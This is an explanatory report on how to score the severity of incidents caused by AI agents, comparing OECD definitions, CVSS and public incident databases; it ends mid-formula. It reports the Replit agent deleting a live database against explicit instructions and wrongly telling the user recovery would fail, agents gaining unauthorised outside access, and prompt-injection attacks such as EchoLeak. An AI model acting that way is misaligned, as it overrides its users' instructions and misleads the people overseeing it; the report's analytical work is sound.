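# Scoring the severity of incidents caused by AI agents

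## What is a severity score for an agent incident, and what is it for?

A severity score is a label or number that records how bad an incident was, or how bad it could have been. Operations engineers, security analysts, regulators and the editors of public databases all assign them, often on scales that predate AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and permissions it has been given. It might answer customers' emails, buy things, or write and run code. When an agent causes damage, someone has to decide how serious it is.

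Two events from the summer of 2025 show why that is awkward. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant Copilot, let researchers extract private data by sending a single email, but Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

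The Replit deletion did more damage than EchoLeak, although the user later recovered the data by hand. EchoLeak could have done more damage, probably by a long way, since a great many firms use Copilot. Someone who cares mostly about conduct would also rank the Replit incident as worse, but for a different reason: the Replit agent ran commands against explicit instructions, whereas Copilot acted on text that an outsider had planted. All three are reasonable ways to judge how bad an incident was, and they don't all rank these two the same way.

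### Incidents, hazards, near misses and vulnerabilities

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial or reputational loss. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

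Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). A near miss is therefore an incident in one collection and a hazard in the other, so a count of "AI incidents" is hard to interpret without knowing which collection it comes from.

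A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone has. EchoLeak was a vulnerability on the day researchers found it. If a criminal had sent the poisoned email and a filter had stopped the data from leaving, that would have been a near miss. If a customer's files had reached the criminal, it would have been an incident with realised harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered. Potential harm is all the harm that could have happened but did not.

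The distinction between actual harm and a hazard is clear in principle but hard to apply. In August 2024 a researcher demonstrated flaws in Copilot at Black Hat, a security conference. *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), a page in the OECD's incident monitor, contains conflicting explanations of how to class the news coverage. One classes the disclosures as actual harms, including data breaches. The other, attached to a Wired article, classes them as a "hazard" on the grounds that no actual harm occurred. A scale that scores only actual harm would therefore give the same demonstration either a substantial score or none, depending on which explanation is used.

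### Severity, likelihood, risk and urgency

Much of the confusion about severity scores comes from using the words "severity", "likelihood" and "risk" loosely. Severity is the size of the consequences, likelihood is how probable they are, and risk, as Perset and Aranda define it, is a function of both. Suppose one flaw has a 1 in 100 chance each year of costing a firm $1 million, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of costing it $20,000. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so on that measure they are equally risky, but the first is fifty times as severe.

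Once an incident has happened, its own likelihood is no longer relevant, but whether it will happen again is still uncertain. The likelihood of recurrence should have a separate entry from the severity of the first occurrence, because a freak accident and a failure that will recur every week can do the same damage the first time.

Specialists who score software flaws have had to repeat for years that severity is different from risk. Their main tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the association that maintains the system, has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, repeats the warning. The base score describes the worst case on a generic system, so the CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System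 version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges organisations to add information about current threats and their own systems before they set priorities.

Urgency is different from all three. It depends on whether harm is still under way and whether quick action would change anything. An agent that leaks ten customer records a minute is a small incident that needs immediate attention, while a huge leak that ended last month is severe but will not get worse if an engineer responds an hour later. Official records of the EchoLeak flaw show the difference between severity and urgency. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a listing by Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), separately lists exploitation as "none", automatable as "yes" and technical impact as "total".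 A team that read only the 9.3 would not learn that CISA had recorded no exploitation.

### What people do with the score

The most immediate use of a severity score is deciding whom to alert. When a monitoring system raises an alarm, the severity level determines which response team receives it, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The level has to be set within minutes, when almost nobody knows what happened. An early score is therefore a guess about how bad the incident might get, and it should err on the high side, because alerting someone needlessly usually does less harm than leaving a serious incident unattended.

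Deciding what to fix first is slower work. A team has to weigh the severity score alongside likelihood, the cost of the repair and the number of other systems with the same fault. If it ranked repairs by past damage alone, it would put a vulnerability like EchoLeak, which caused no known damage, at the bottom of the list.

Regulators need a threshold for which incidents must be reported. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compromised agent does not trigger this duty unless such harm follows. A security team can therefore be right to call a flaw critical even when its lawyers are right that there is nothing to report.

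Statistics also require the same label to mean the same thing across firms, countries and years. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for reports so that governments can spot high-risk systems and assess their effects, and it treats severity as part of the description of harm. Even with a perfect scale, someone must decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm when one model affects many people slightly.

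Realised harm matters less for learning than for any other use of a severity score. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents because both expose causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI agents. If an agent tries to delete a database and fails because its password has expired, it has done no damage, but an engineer would still want to know why it tried.

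The Replit case suggests that one number cannot serve all these purposes, because the facts known about an incident can change. The agent first told the user that restoring the data would not work. A responder who believed that would have scored the incident as an unrecoverable loss, and would have been right to do so on the information available. The user then recovered the data. Yet the explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which the page marks as AI-generated, describes "permanent data loss". The early score was useful for calling people in but would be wrong in a table of annual losses. If the firm never revises it, the statistics will overstate the damage, but if the firm overwrites it, nobody can later judge whether the response was sensible.

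The obvious remedy is to keep both scores, each with its date and a note of what people knew at the time. Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form that does something similar. Reporters file initial, follow-up and final versions, and mark entries such as the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.

A single severity level is still useful because an engineer responding to an incident at three in the morning can read it faster than a page of separate ratings. Someone will always want to combine the ratings into one level, so it matters how they do it.

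### Combining several harms into one score

Most severity scales are ordinal, which means that their levels have an order and nothing more. Take an invented scale:

1. a nuisance
2. harm that someone can undo within a day
3. harm that takes weeks to undo
4. serious and lasting harm
5. loss of life, or something comparable

Severity scores rank incidents, but they can't be added or multiplied. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not twice as bad, and two 2s do not make a 4. For example, two databases that an engineer restores the same day do not amount to serious and lasting harm. Letters from A to E would carry the same information without suggesting that scores can be added.

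Scoring becomes difficult when one incident does several kinds of harm. Suppose raters grade two incidents for data loss, privacy and disruption. In the first, an agent permanently deletes a firm's order history but causes little other trouble, so they rate it 4 for data loss, 1 for privacy and 1 for disruption. In the second, an agent corrupts some records, exposes some customers' details and takes a service down for an afternoon, so they rate it 3, 3 and 2.

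| Method | Wiped history (4, 1, 1) | Mixed damage (3, 3, 2) | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | Wiped history |
| Sum | 6 | 8 | Mixed damage |
| Average, equal weights | 2.00 | 2.67 | Mixed damage |
| Average, 70% on data loss, 15% on each of the others | 3.10 | 2.85 | Wiped history |

The ratings stay the same and only the method changes. With the weighted average, the ranking depends on a weight that someone picked. If data loss gets weight *w* and the other two harms split the remainder equally, the wiped history scores 1 + 3*w* and the mixed damage scores 2.5 + 0.5*w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 0.6, and the wiped history ranks as worse only above that. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides which incident ranks as worse, perhaps without noticing.

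A more basic problem is that adding the levels treats every step on the scale as the same size. If each level is instead *r* times as bad as the one below it, levels 1 to 4 are worth 1, *r*, *r*² and *r*³. The wiped history then totals *r*³ + 2 and the mixed damage 2*r*² + *r*. Both come to 10 when *r* is 2. For any larger *r*, the wiped history is worse, which reverses the ranking by sum even though no rater has changed a rating. The levels themselves don't determine *r*. Finding it would require a real unit, such as money or hours of downtime, and such units exist for some harms but hardly at all for others.

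The maximum passes this test because it uses only the order of the levels. It still requires a 4 for privacy to be about as bad as a 4 for data loss. Its weakness is that it ignores every rating except the highest, so an incident with ratings of 4, 4 and 4 ties with the wiped history.

Adding category scores together counts some harms twice. Perset and Aranda note that a copyright violation may fall under both rights and property in their scheme, so a sum would include it in each. An average falls when a category with little harm is added, even though the incident did no less harm.

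The same choice arises when summarising many incidents. Perset and Aranda allow that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The maximum of a thousand level-2 incidents is still 2, which hides the accumulation, and their sum is 2,000, which is meaningless on a scale that stops at 5. Reporting the number of incidents at each level avoids both problems. For a single incident, the maximum is the easiest of the three methods to defend, provided that the separate ratings are shown next to it.

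### Why agents are harder to score than single outputs

A rater can assess a chatbot's wrong answer by looking at the question, the answer and whatever followed. An agent incident, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. Suppose an agent misreads a request, copies a confidential file to the wrong folder, shares the folder with a supplier and then deletes the original. A rater could count this as one incident or three. Scoring only the deletion misses the leak, while scoring each step may count the same harm more than once. The start of an incident can also be hard to find. If an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory bit by bit, the first step may be months old, and the logs may be gone, before anyone notices the last.

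Because agents act with delegated permissions, the harm an incident causes can differ from the harm it could have caused. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent whose user had given it remote access to a computer, and which made changes that left the machine unusable. The actual harm was limited to that computer, but the same mistake by an agent with access to a hospital's servers could have done much more harm. To score potential harm, a rater must therefore know which systems the agent could have accessed as well as those it did. The rater also needs to know whose authority the agent was using, since an agent may act with its user's own permissions or under a separate identity.

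An agent's formal permissions also don't determine how much freedom it had in practice. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy in effect during the incident. At one end of their range, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a person approves and deploys it. At the other, the agent runs the code with nobody watching. The people whose data leaked are equally badly off in both cases, so the damage score should be the same, though the score for the agent's conduct perhaps should differ.

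Several parties usually contribute to an incident: the company that trained the model, the firm that deployed the agent, the user, the makers of the agent's tools, and sometimes other agents. They see different parts of the event and bear different parts of the loss. A refund sent to the wrong account is a negligible loss for a bank but could be a month's rent for a customer. Pustozerova and colleagues allow that there may be no single true account of an incident, only several "realities". That probably goes too far when the question is whether a file was deleted. It is more plausible when harm results from a person acting on an agent's advice, because people can honestly disagree about how much the advice contributed.

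Traditional security reporting assumes a malicious outsider, a flaw and a victim who operates the flawed system. Many agent incidents have no malicious outsider, and some have no flaw. An agent can carry out a dangerous instruction from a legitimate, logged-in user, and components that each work as designed can cause harm in combination. Pustozerova and colleagues also point to recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The victims were organisations that had never chosen to use the agents.

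## What do public incident databases record, and how do they grade harm?

Readers can compare the Replit deletion with other incidents in four public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. All four cover every kind of AI, including deepfakes, biased hiring tools and self-driving cars as well as agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a fifth database, which focuses on agents.

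### What each database admits

In the AIID's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event and then ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The harm must be more than ordinary friction. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that someone later had to correct can qualify, but a chatbot outage usually doesn't, however many users complain. The database records public allegations without determining whether they are true.

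The guide also counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerously moving robot qualifies, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually doesn't. By the same rule, the AIID normally wouldn't record an incident if an agent's built-in filter blocked a leak at the last moment.

Demonstrations of security flaws go into a separate class called "issues", unless an attacker used the flaw or came credibly close to harming a real target. EchoLeak would therefore be an issue and the Replit deletion an incident. Editors may use the tag for AI agents only when evidence other than a vendor's marketing shows that the system took consequential action over several steps, through tools or delegated authority.

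The AIID counts incidents, and one incident can have many reports. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). A later lawsuit or apology is added to the existing record. But a coordinated campaign and one event within it may have separate records, so adding up damage across records can count some of it twice.

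According to Kumar and colleagues, the OECD monitor groups news stories into incidents or hazards and generates labels for harm, severity, affected groups and geography. The OECD has three grades for actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) and two for potential harm (hazard and serious hazard), which Perset and Aranda set out in their definitions paper.

People curate the AIAAIC Repository by hand from public sources. It includes "controversies" as well as incidents, and it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and adds ratings, so events that the AIID's editors reject don't get an MIT score. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker had classified 1,600 AIID incidents.

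| Collection | What it admits | Sources | Counting unit | Severity grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm from a specific event | Public reports that volunteers and experts submit | Incident, with one or more reports | Only in optional taxonomies |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | News stories | Cluster of stories about one incident or hazard | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Public sources | Incident or controversy | None among its principal labels |
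| MIT tracker | The AIID's incidents | The AIID's reports | The AIID's incident | Five levels in each harm category |

### Tangible and intangible harm

Much of the vocabulary for grading harm comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* divides harm into tangible and intangible. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly, or has no material or physical effect. Injuries, financial loss and property damage are usually tangible. By this definition, a leak of customers' details is intangible until somebody uses them to steal money.

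CSET's practical reason for separating tangible from intangible harm is that people detect tangible harm more easily, so data about it are more consistent and less noisy. A database that graded only tangible harm would therefore produce cleaner figures, but it would miss most privacy violations and most of the harm done when an agent frightens or manipulates someone.

The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that might occur. Krawczyk and colleagues list its four conditions for an AI harm: an entity that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators who apply CSET's questions in the AI Incident Database decide whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether AI was involved, which is a separate question. This is sensible because it keeps doubts about causation from lowering the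 estimate of the damage.

An earlier severity field in the AI Incident Database did not separate actual harm from near misses. Its grades ran from "negligible" to "critical", and "moderate" covered both people who were injured and people who were nearly injured. An incident in which a car broke a pedestrian's leg and one in which a car narrowly missed a pedestrian could both be graded "moderate", so readers could not tell from the field how much harm had occurred.

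Few incidents have CSET classifications. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 that did and used them to illustrate what annotation could do. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records contain only core details such as the date, the deployer and the harmed parties.

### The MIT severity scale

The MIT tracker tries to fill that gap by using a large language model to rate severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original procedure, which used two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident. The first request summarised the reports and listed the harms in each category. The second rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led the model to misclassify incidents. As a result, a harm missing from the list can't be rated properly. The tool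 stores a short justification for each decision, so readers can see the reason given for a rating. Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's.

Arcola AI now builds and runs the pipeline. The pipeline still used Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a plan to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. An incident's score can therefore change even if nobody has learned anything new about it. Anyone who cites a rating should give the export date.

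The current taxonomy page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists thirteen categories of harm. Five of the original ten cover physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover privacy, democratic norms, human and civil rights, differential treatment, and toxic or malicious content. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The June 2026 pilot study rated only the original ten, and at least one MIT page still gives the number as ten. For agents that talk to people, psychological harm is probably the most important addition, since the older scale had no obvious place for the distress of someone an agent had pressured.

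Each category has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The fullest public descriptions of these levels come from MIT FutureTech, a research group that adapted the scale for a survey of experts, so the tracker's own wording may differ. The descriptions for five of the categories are roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
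|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or brief local disruption | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Moderate to significant local disruption | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
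| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Regional or national collapse | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
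| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy | Continental or global collapse | Global democratic collapse |

The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain that their pilot version set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion because estimates of current damage already exceeded the original figure, and they left the level below unchanged. The gap matters little in a forecasting survey, but an incident scale with the same gap could not classify a $50 billion loss.

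The levels of the scale are also very wide, and their width varies by category. In the invented scale discussed earlier, *r* was how many times worse each level is than the one below. For money, *r* is 100 between the lower levels. The upper limit for privacy harm is 1,000 times higher at level 3 than at level 2, and the fourth level of physical harm covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a million. No single *r* fits every category, so a sum of ratings across categories has no clear meaning.

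Using an incident's highest rating avoids adding ratings across categories, but the levels don't obviously match from one category to another. In the survey's version, one death and the exposure of half a million people's identifiable data both get a 3, while election interference and a severe injury both get a 2. Mylius explicitly declines to claim that levels are equivalent across categories. Yet the tracker's charts offer a preset view that the MIT AI Risk Initiative labels "highest rating in any category", and MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible. The view is useful for finding cases to read, but much less useful for ranking which incidents were worst.

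For agent incidents, the bottom of the scale causes more problems than the top. Under the survey's bands, an agent that sends $9,000 of a family's savings to the wrong account causes negligible financial harm, the same rating as an incident in which nobody lost money. Deleted data also have no category of their own, so a rater would have to treat the Replit database as property or estimate its value in dollars. Public reports seldom contain enough information for that estimate.

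The tracker's research export also splits each category into three severity columns. The direct column covers harm the incident caused directly, the indirect column covers secondary or mediated harm, and the inferred column holds a rating the model infers from the information it has about the incident. If an agent exposes passwords and a thief later uses them, the theft might appear under indirect financial loss. The column wouldn't record whether the agent, the thief or a careless employee took the decisive step.

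### What the Lorenz-zonoid study found

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses these three columns to study which harms deserve priority when there are no reliable numbers for severity. Its data, exported on 10 June 2026, covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has a rating in all three columns for each of the original ten categories, which makes 44,940 ratings.

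The analysis first scores each column separately, using an index that rises as more incidents fall near the top of the ordered scale. In the direct column, toxic or malicious content scored highest (0.3588) and environmental damage lowest (0.2499). Scores in the inferred column were at least as high in every category. For financial loss, the score was 0.3063 in the direct column and 0.3678 in the inferred column. A study that quotes "severity" from the tracker could therefore make financial harm look better or worse depending on which column it uses.

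The study's main analysis combines the columns. Economists draw a Lorenz curve by sorting people from poorest to richest and plotting their cumulative share of income, and the Gini index summarises how unequal the distribution is. With several quantities there is no single order to sort by, so the study uses a Lorenz zonoid. Every possible subset of the observations gives a point, whose coordinates are the subset's share of the observations and its share of each quantity's total. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. In the study's example of five pairs of numbers, whose totals are 19 and 29, the subset (1, 4) and (2, 3) gives the point (2/5, 3/19, 7/29).

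When the study applies this to the tracker, the five "observations" are the severity levels, and the three quantities are the numbers of incidents at each level in the direct, indirect and inferred columns. One of its two main indices is

R = (1 / 2*dn*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

where *n* is 5 levels, *d* is 3 columns, aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level *i* in column *s*, and āₛ is that column's average. R is high when incidents pile up at one level. It makes no difference which level that is.

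Environmental damage ranked highest at 0.4612, followed by infrastructure (0.4592), property (0.4500), physical harm (0.4377) and democratic norms (0.4196). Toxic or malicious content ranked lowest at 0.3592. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the highest-ranked categories may warrant closer examination when people prioritize mitigation.

That advice doesn't follow from the numbers. Environmental damage comes top because the model's ratings show almost none of it. If every incident were rated 1 for environmental damage in all three columns, the formula would give 8 × 5√3 / 150, or about 0.462, almost exactly the value that the study reports. The tracker's data are close to that case, since only one incident has a direct environmental rating above "negligible", according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. On this scale, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm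 of that type.

The rest of the ranking is also the reverse of the ranking for direct severity, except that financial loss and differential treatment swap places. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity or prevalence, and they advise readers to consider the single-column results too. But a reader who used the headline ranking to set priorities would start with the categories in which the tracker records the least harm.

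The count at each level is more informative. For direct financial loss, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. Ten is surprisingly many if a 5 means a loss anywhere near $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, so someone should probably check those ten by hand.

### The Agent Incident Registry

None of the four general databases requires records to include what the agent did, how independently it acted or which tools it had. Kumar and colleagues tried to collect this information in the Agent Incident Registry. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record has a source that the team could retrieve and a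 verbatim quotation from it. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they lacked this support.

The registry covers self-driving vehicles and other physical systems. It excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output and most cases in which someone merely tricks a chatbot into producing forbidden text. A record can describe a single event, a flaw or a whole criminal campaign, and it counts once regardless of the number of victims.

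The registry's most useful feature is a strict yes-or-no field for realised harm. The field is "yes" for the Replit deletion but "no" for EchoLeak, because a working attack on a live product counts only as a demonstrated capability until somebody documents harm.

Deciding whether harm was realised still takes judgement. One research demonstration counts as realised because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Another counts because of more than 30,000 authentic downloads and use in company repositories. These are real consequences, but they get the same "yes" as a wiped production database because the field records only whether harm happened, not how much.

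A separate field records the causal role of the AI system.

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| A person acted on the output | 36 | 31 | 86% |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 | 0 | – |

Kumar and colleagues base their main results on 336 core records, which cover only generative systems in which the agent itself acted. Of these records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

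### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The full catalogue shows why that figure doesn't mean that an agent incident, or an agent, has a one-in-four chance of doing damage.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

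Researchers and vendors who disclose flaws responsibly try to do so before anyone gets hurt, and they nearly always succeed. Disclosures and demonstrations supply 285 records, of which only five involve realised harm. The other two routes supply 202 records, of which 179 do. The overall share of records with realised harm, 184 of 487 or 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many records come from each route. If researchers had disclosed twice as many flaws, with the same small proportion of realised harm, the share would have fallen to 27% even though agents were no safer. If the registry had left out disclosures and demonstrations, the share would have been 89%.

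A single prolific website can also shift the share of core records that involve realised harm. The largest source, an independent security researcher's site, supplies 75 of the 336 core records, none with realised harm. Excluding it raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. None of these figures is a failure rate, which would also require counting the times people ran agents and nothing went wrong.

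The 95% rate of realised harm among the 92 failures without an adversary needs the same care. These failures have no attacker to publicise them and usually no researcher to write them up, so they tend to become public because something broke. The group also includes failures of physical systems. Only 38 of the 92 are in the core set, and 34 of those involved realised harm.

The group does establish that agents cause real damage with nobody attacking them, by running destructive commands or publishing things unprompted. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test relied on instructions planted by an attacker, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database during a freeze on changes.

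Selection is even stronger for the 36 records in which a person acted on the output. If an agent gives dangerous advice and the user ignores it, there is usually nothing to report, and the case is excluded from this group by definition. Realised harm occurred in 31 of the 36 cases, but because of this selection, that figure can't show that human involvement makes harm more likely. Harm through a person's action is still common enough in public records that a severity scale needs to include it.

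In the core set, the share of records with realised harm rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the records came by different routes. Those of assistants are mostly disclosures and demonstrations, while most of those of fully autonomous systems come from real attacks and failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue to give each group the same mix of routes, the shares were 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These adjusted figures depend on a few very small groups, so they don't settle whether autonomy makes harm more likely.

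### What the registry could not measure

The registry's designers wanted to record whether the damage was reversible and roughly how much money it cost, but they had to leave both fields out of the analysis because too few sources contained the information. Advisories explain how a flaw works and news stories explain what went wrong, but neither is likely to document recovery or financial losses. The registry leaves a field unknown when the source lacks the information. This is better than guessing, but it means that the best collection of agent incidents doesn't show which ones were expensive or caused permanent damage. The level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and 390 have no information about how the safeguards performed.

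Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest in both collecting and coding the records. They also use the registry to generate scenarios for security testing. Such a company gains if agents look dangerous and existing tests look inadequate. They repeatedly warn against reading the paper's shares as risks, which counts in its favour. Still, one curator made or settled the initial labels, the second reviewer could see them, and a correction process independent of the company was not yet running when the team froze the data, so someone with no commercial interest in the results should recode a sample.

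### What never reaches a database

News-based collections include only incidents that someone has made public. If an agent corrupts a firm's accounts and an engineer restores them from a backup without anyone telling the public, journalists won't hear of it. The incidents that do become public tend to be those that make a good story. In the export that Giudici and colleagues used, 567 of the 1,498 incidents concerned malicious actors and only 42 concerned human–computer interaction. Around half of the tracker's reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. These figures certainly reflect what people report, though they may also partly reflect what agents and other systems do.

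Slow harms are hard to capture because all of these collections are organized around events. The MIT scale rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many of them, such as lost jobs. The AIID classifies a study of aggregate harm as an issue rather than an incident unless the study identifies particular events. If an agent overcharged a million customers by a dollar each, the overcharging might appear as one incident, or not at all if nobody noticed the pattern.

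Disclosure-based collection has a different bias, towards products that security researchers like to examine and vendors that publish their flaws. A firm with a mature disclosure programme can therefore look worse than one that discloses nothing. This method also misses most cases where a safeguard worked. The registry's searches were in English, and it doesn't code the country or language of its cases, so readers can't use it to estimate how many incidents it misses outside the English-speaking world.

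Older reporting systems acknowledge the same limits. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's voluntary scheme for aviation reports states that its data can't show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. A public database of security breaches warns that disclosure laws skew what it receives. Both are still useful for finding out how things go wrong. A rater would usually have to ask the organisation that ran the agent what an incident cost and what the chance of undoing it was.

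## Do vulnerability scores such as CVSS fit what agents do?

Security teams already share a severity scale, CVSS, so reusing it would be the easiest way to score agent incidents. It works fairly well for EchoLeak but hardly at all for the Replit deletion. CVSS rates flaws, which exist whether or not anyone exploits them, while the Replit deletion was an event, and it is hard to say what the flaw was.

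### How CVSS 4.0 produces a score

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a rater makes eleven basic choices about a vulnerability, five of which describe how hard the attack is.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get round built-in defences | Low, high |
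| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as timing | None, present |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User Interaction | Whether somebody else must take part | None, passive, active |

"Passive" interaction covers involuntary help, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered, while "active" interaction covers conscious steps, such as dismissing a security warning. The score is highest when the attacker needs nobody's help. That makes sense for ranking attacks, but it poorly suits cases where an agent talks someone into a harmful act, because the person's involvement lowers the score.

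The other six choices describe the damage. The rater grades the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack reaches through it. If an attacker takes over an email agent and uses it to corrupt a separate payroll system, the mailbox counts as part of the vulnerable system and the payroll system as a subsequent one. Raters should count only the damage that the attack adds. If an attacker could already read a file and the attack lets them change it too, the rater counts a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality.

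CVSS 4.0 has two optional ways to record the risk of physical injury. A vendor can mark a flaw as a safety risk, but this never changes the score. An organisation that uses the product can enter "safety" as the impact on subsequent systems, which can raise the score. Both options require that the flaw could predictably cause at least a major injury, so distress doesn't qualify.

An example from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, shows how the choices become a number. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent shuts off the water supply and starts decontamination. OWASP rates the attack as coming from an adjacent network, with low complexity and no special requirements, and as needing high privileges but no user interaction. It records a high loss of integrity and availability for the vulnerable system,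 no loss of confidentiality, and no impact on subsequent systems.

1. The calculator sorts the choices into six groups and gives each group a level, with 0 as the most severe. The water agent gets 1 for the attacker's access, 0 for complexity and requirements, 1 for damage to the vulnerable system and 2 for damage to subsequent systems. The last two groups cover known attacks and the importance of the system to its owner. Both default to the worst case, 0.
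2. The calculator looks up the combination, 1-0-1-2-0-0, in a table. Two of the groups overlap, so there are 270 possible combinations, which cover about 15 million different sets of choices. FIRST built the table by having experts compare examples from the combinations, using their answers to rank all 270, and then fitting the ranking into the range from 0 to 10.
3. The table gives the score for the worst case within the combination. The calculator then subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe than that.

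The third step uses the formula

score = *S* − (1/*k*) Σᵢ Δᵢ *d*ᵢ/*D*ᵢ

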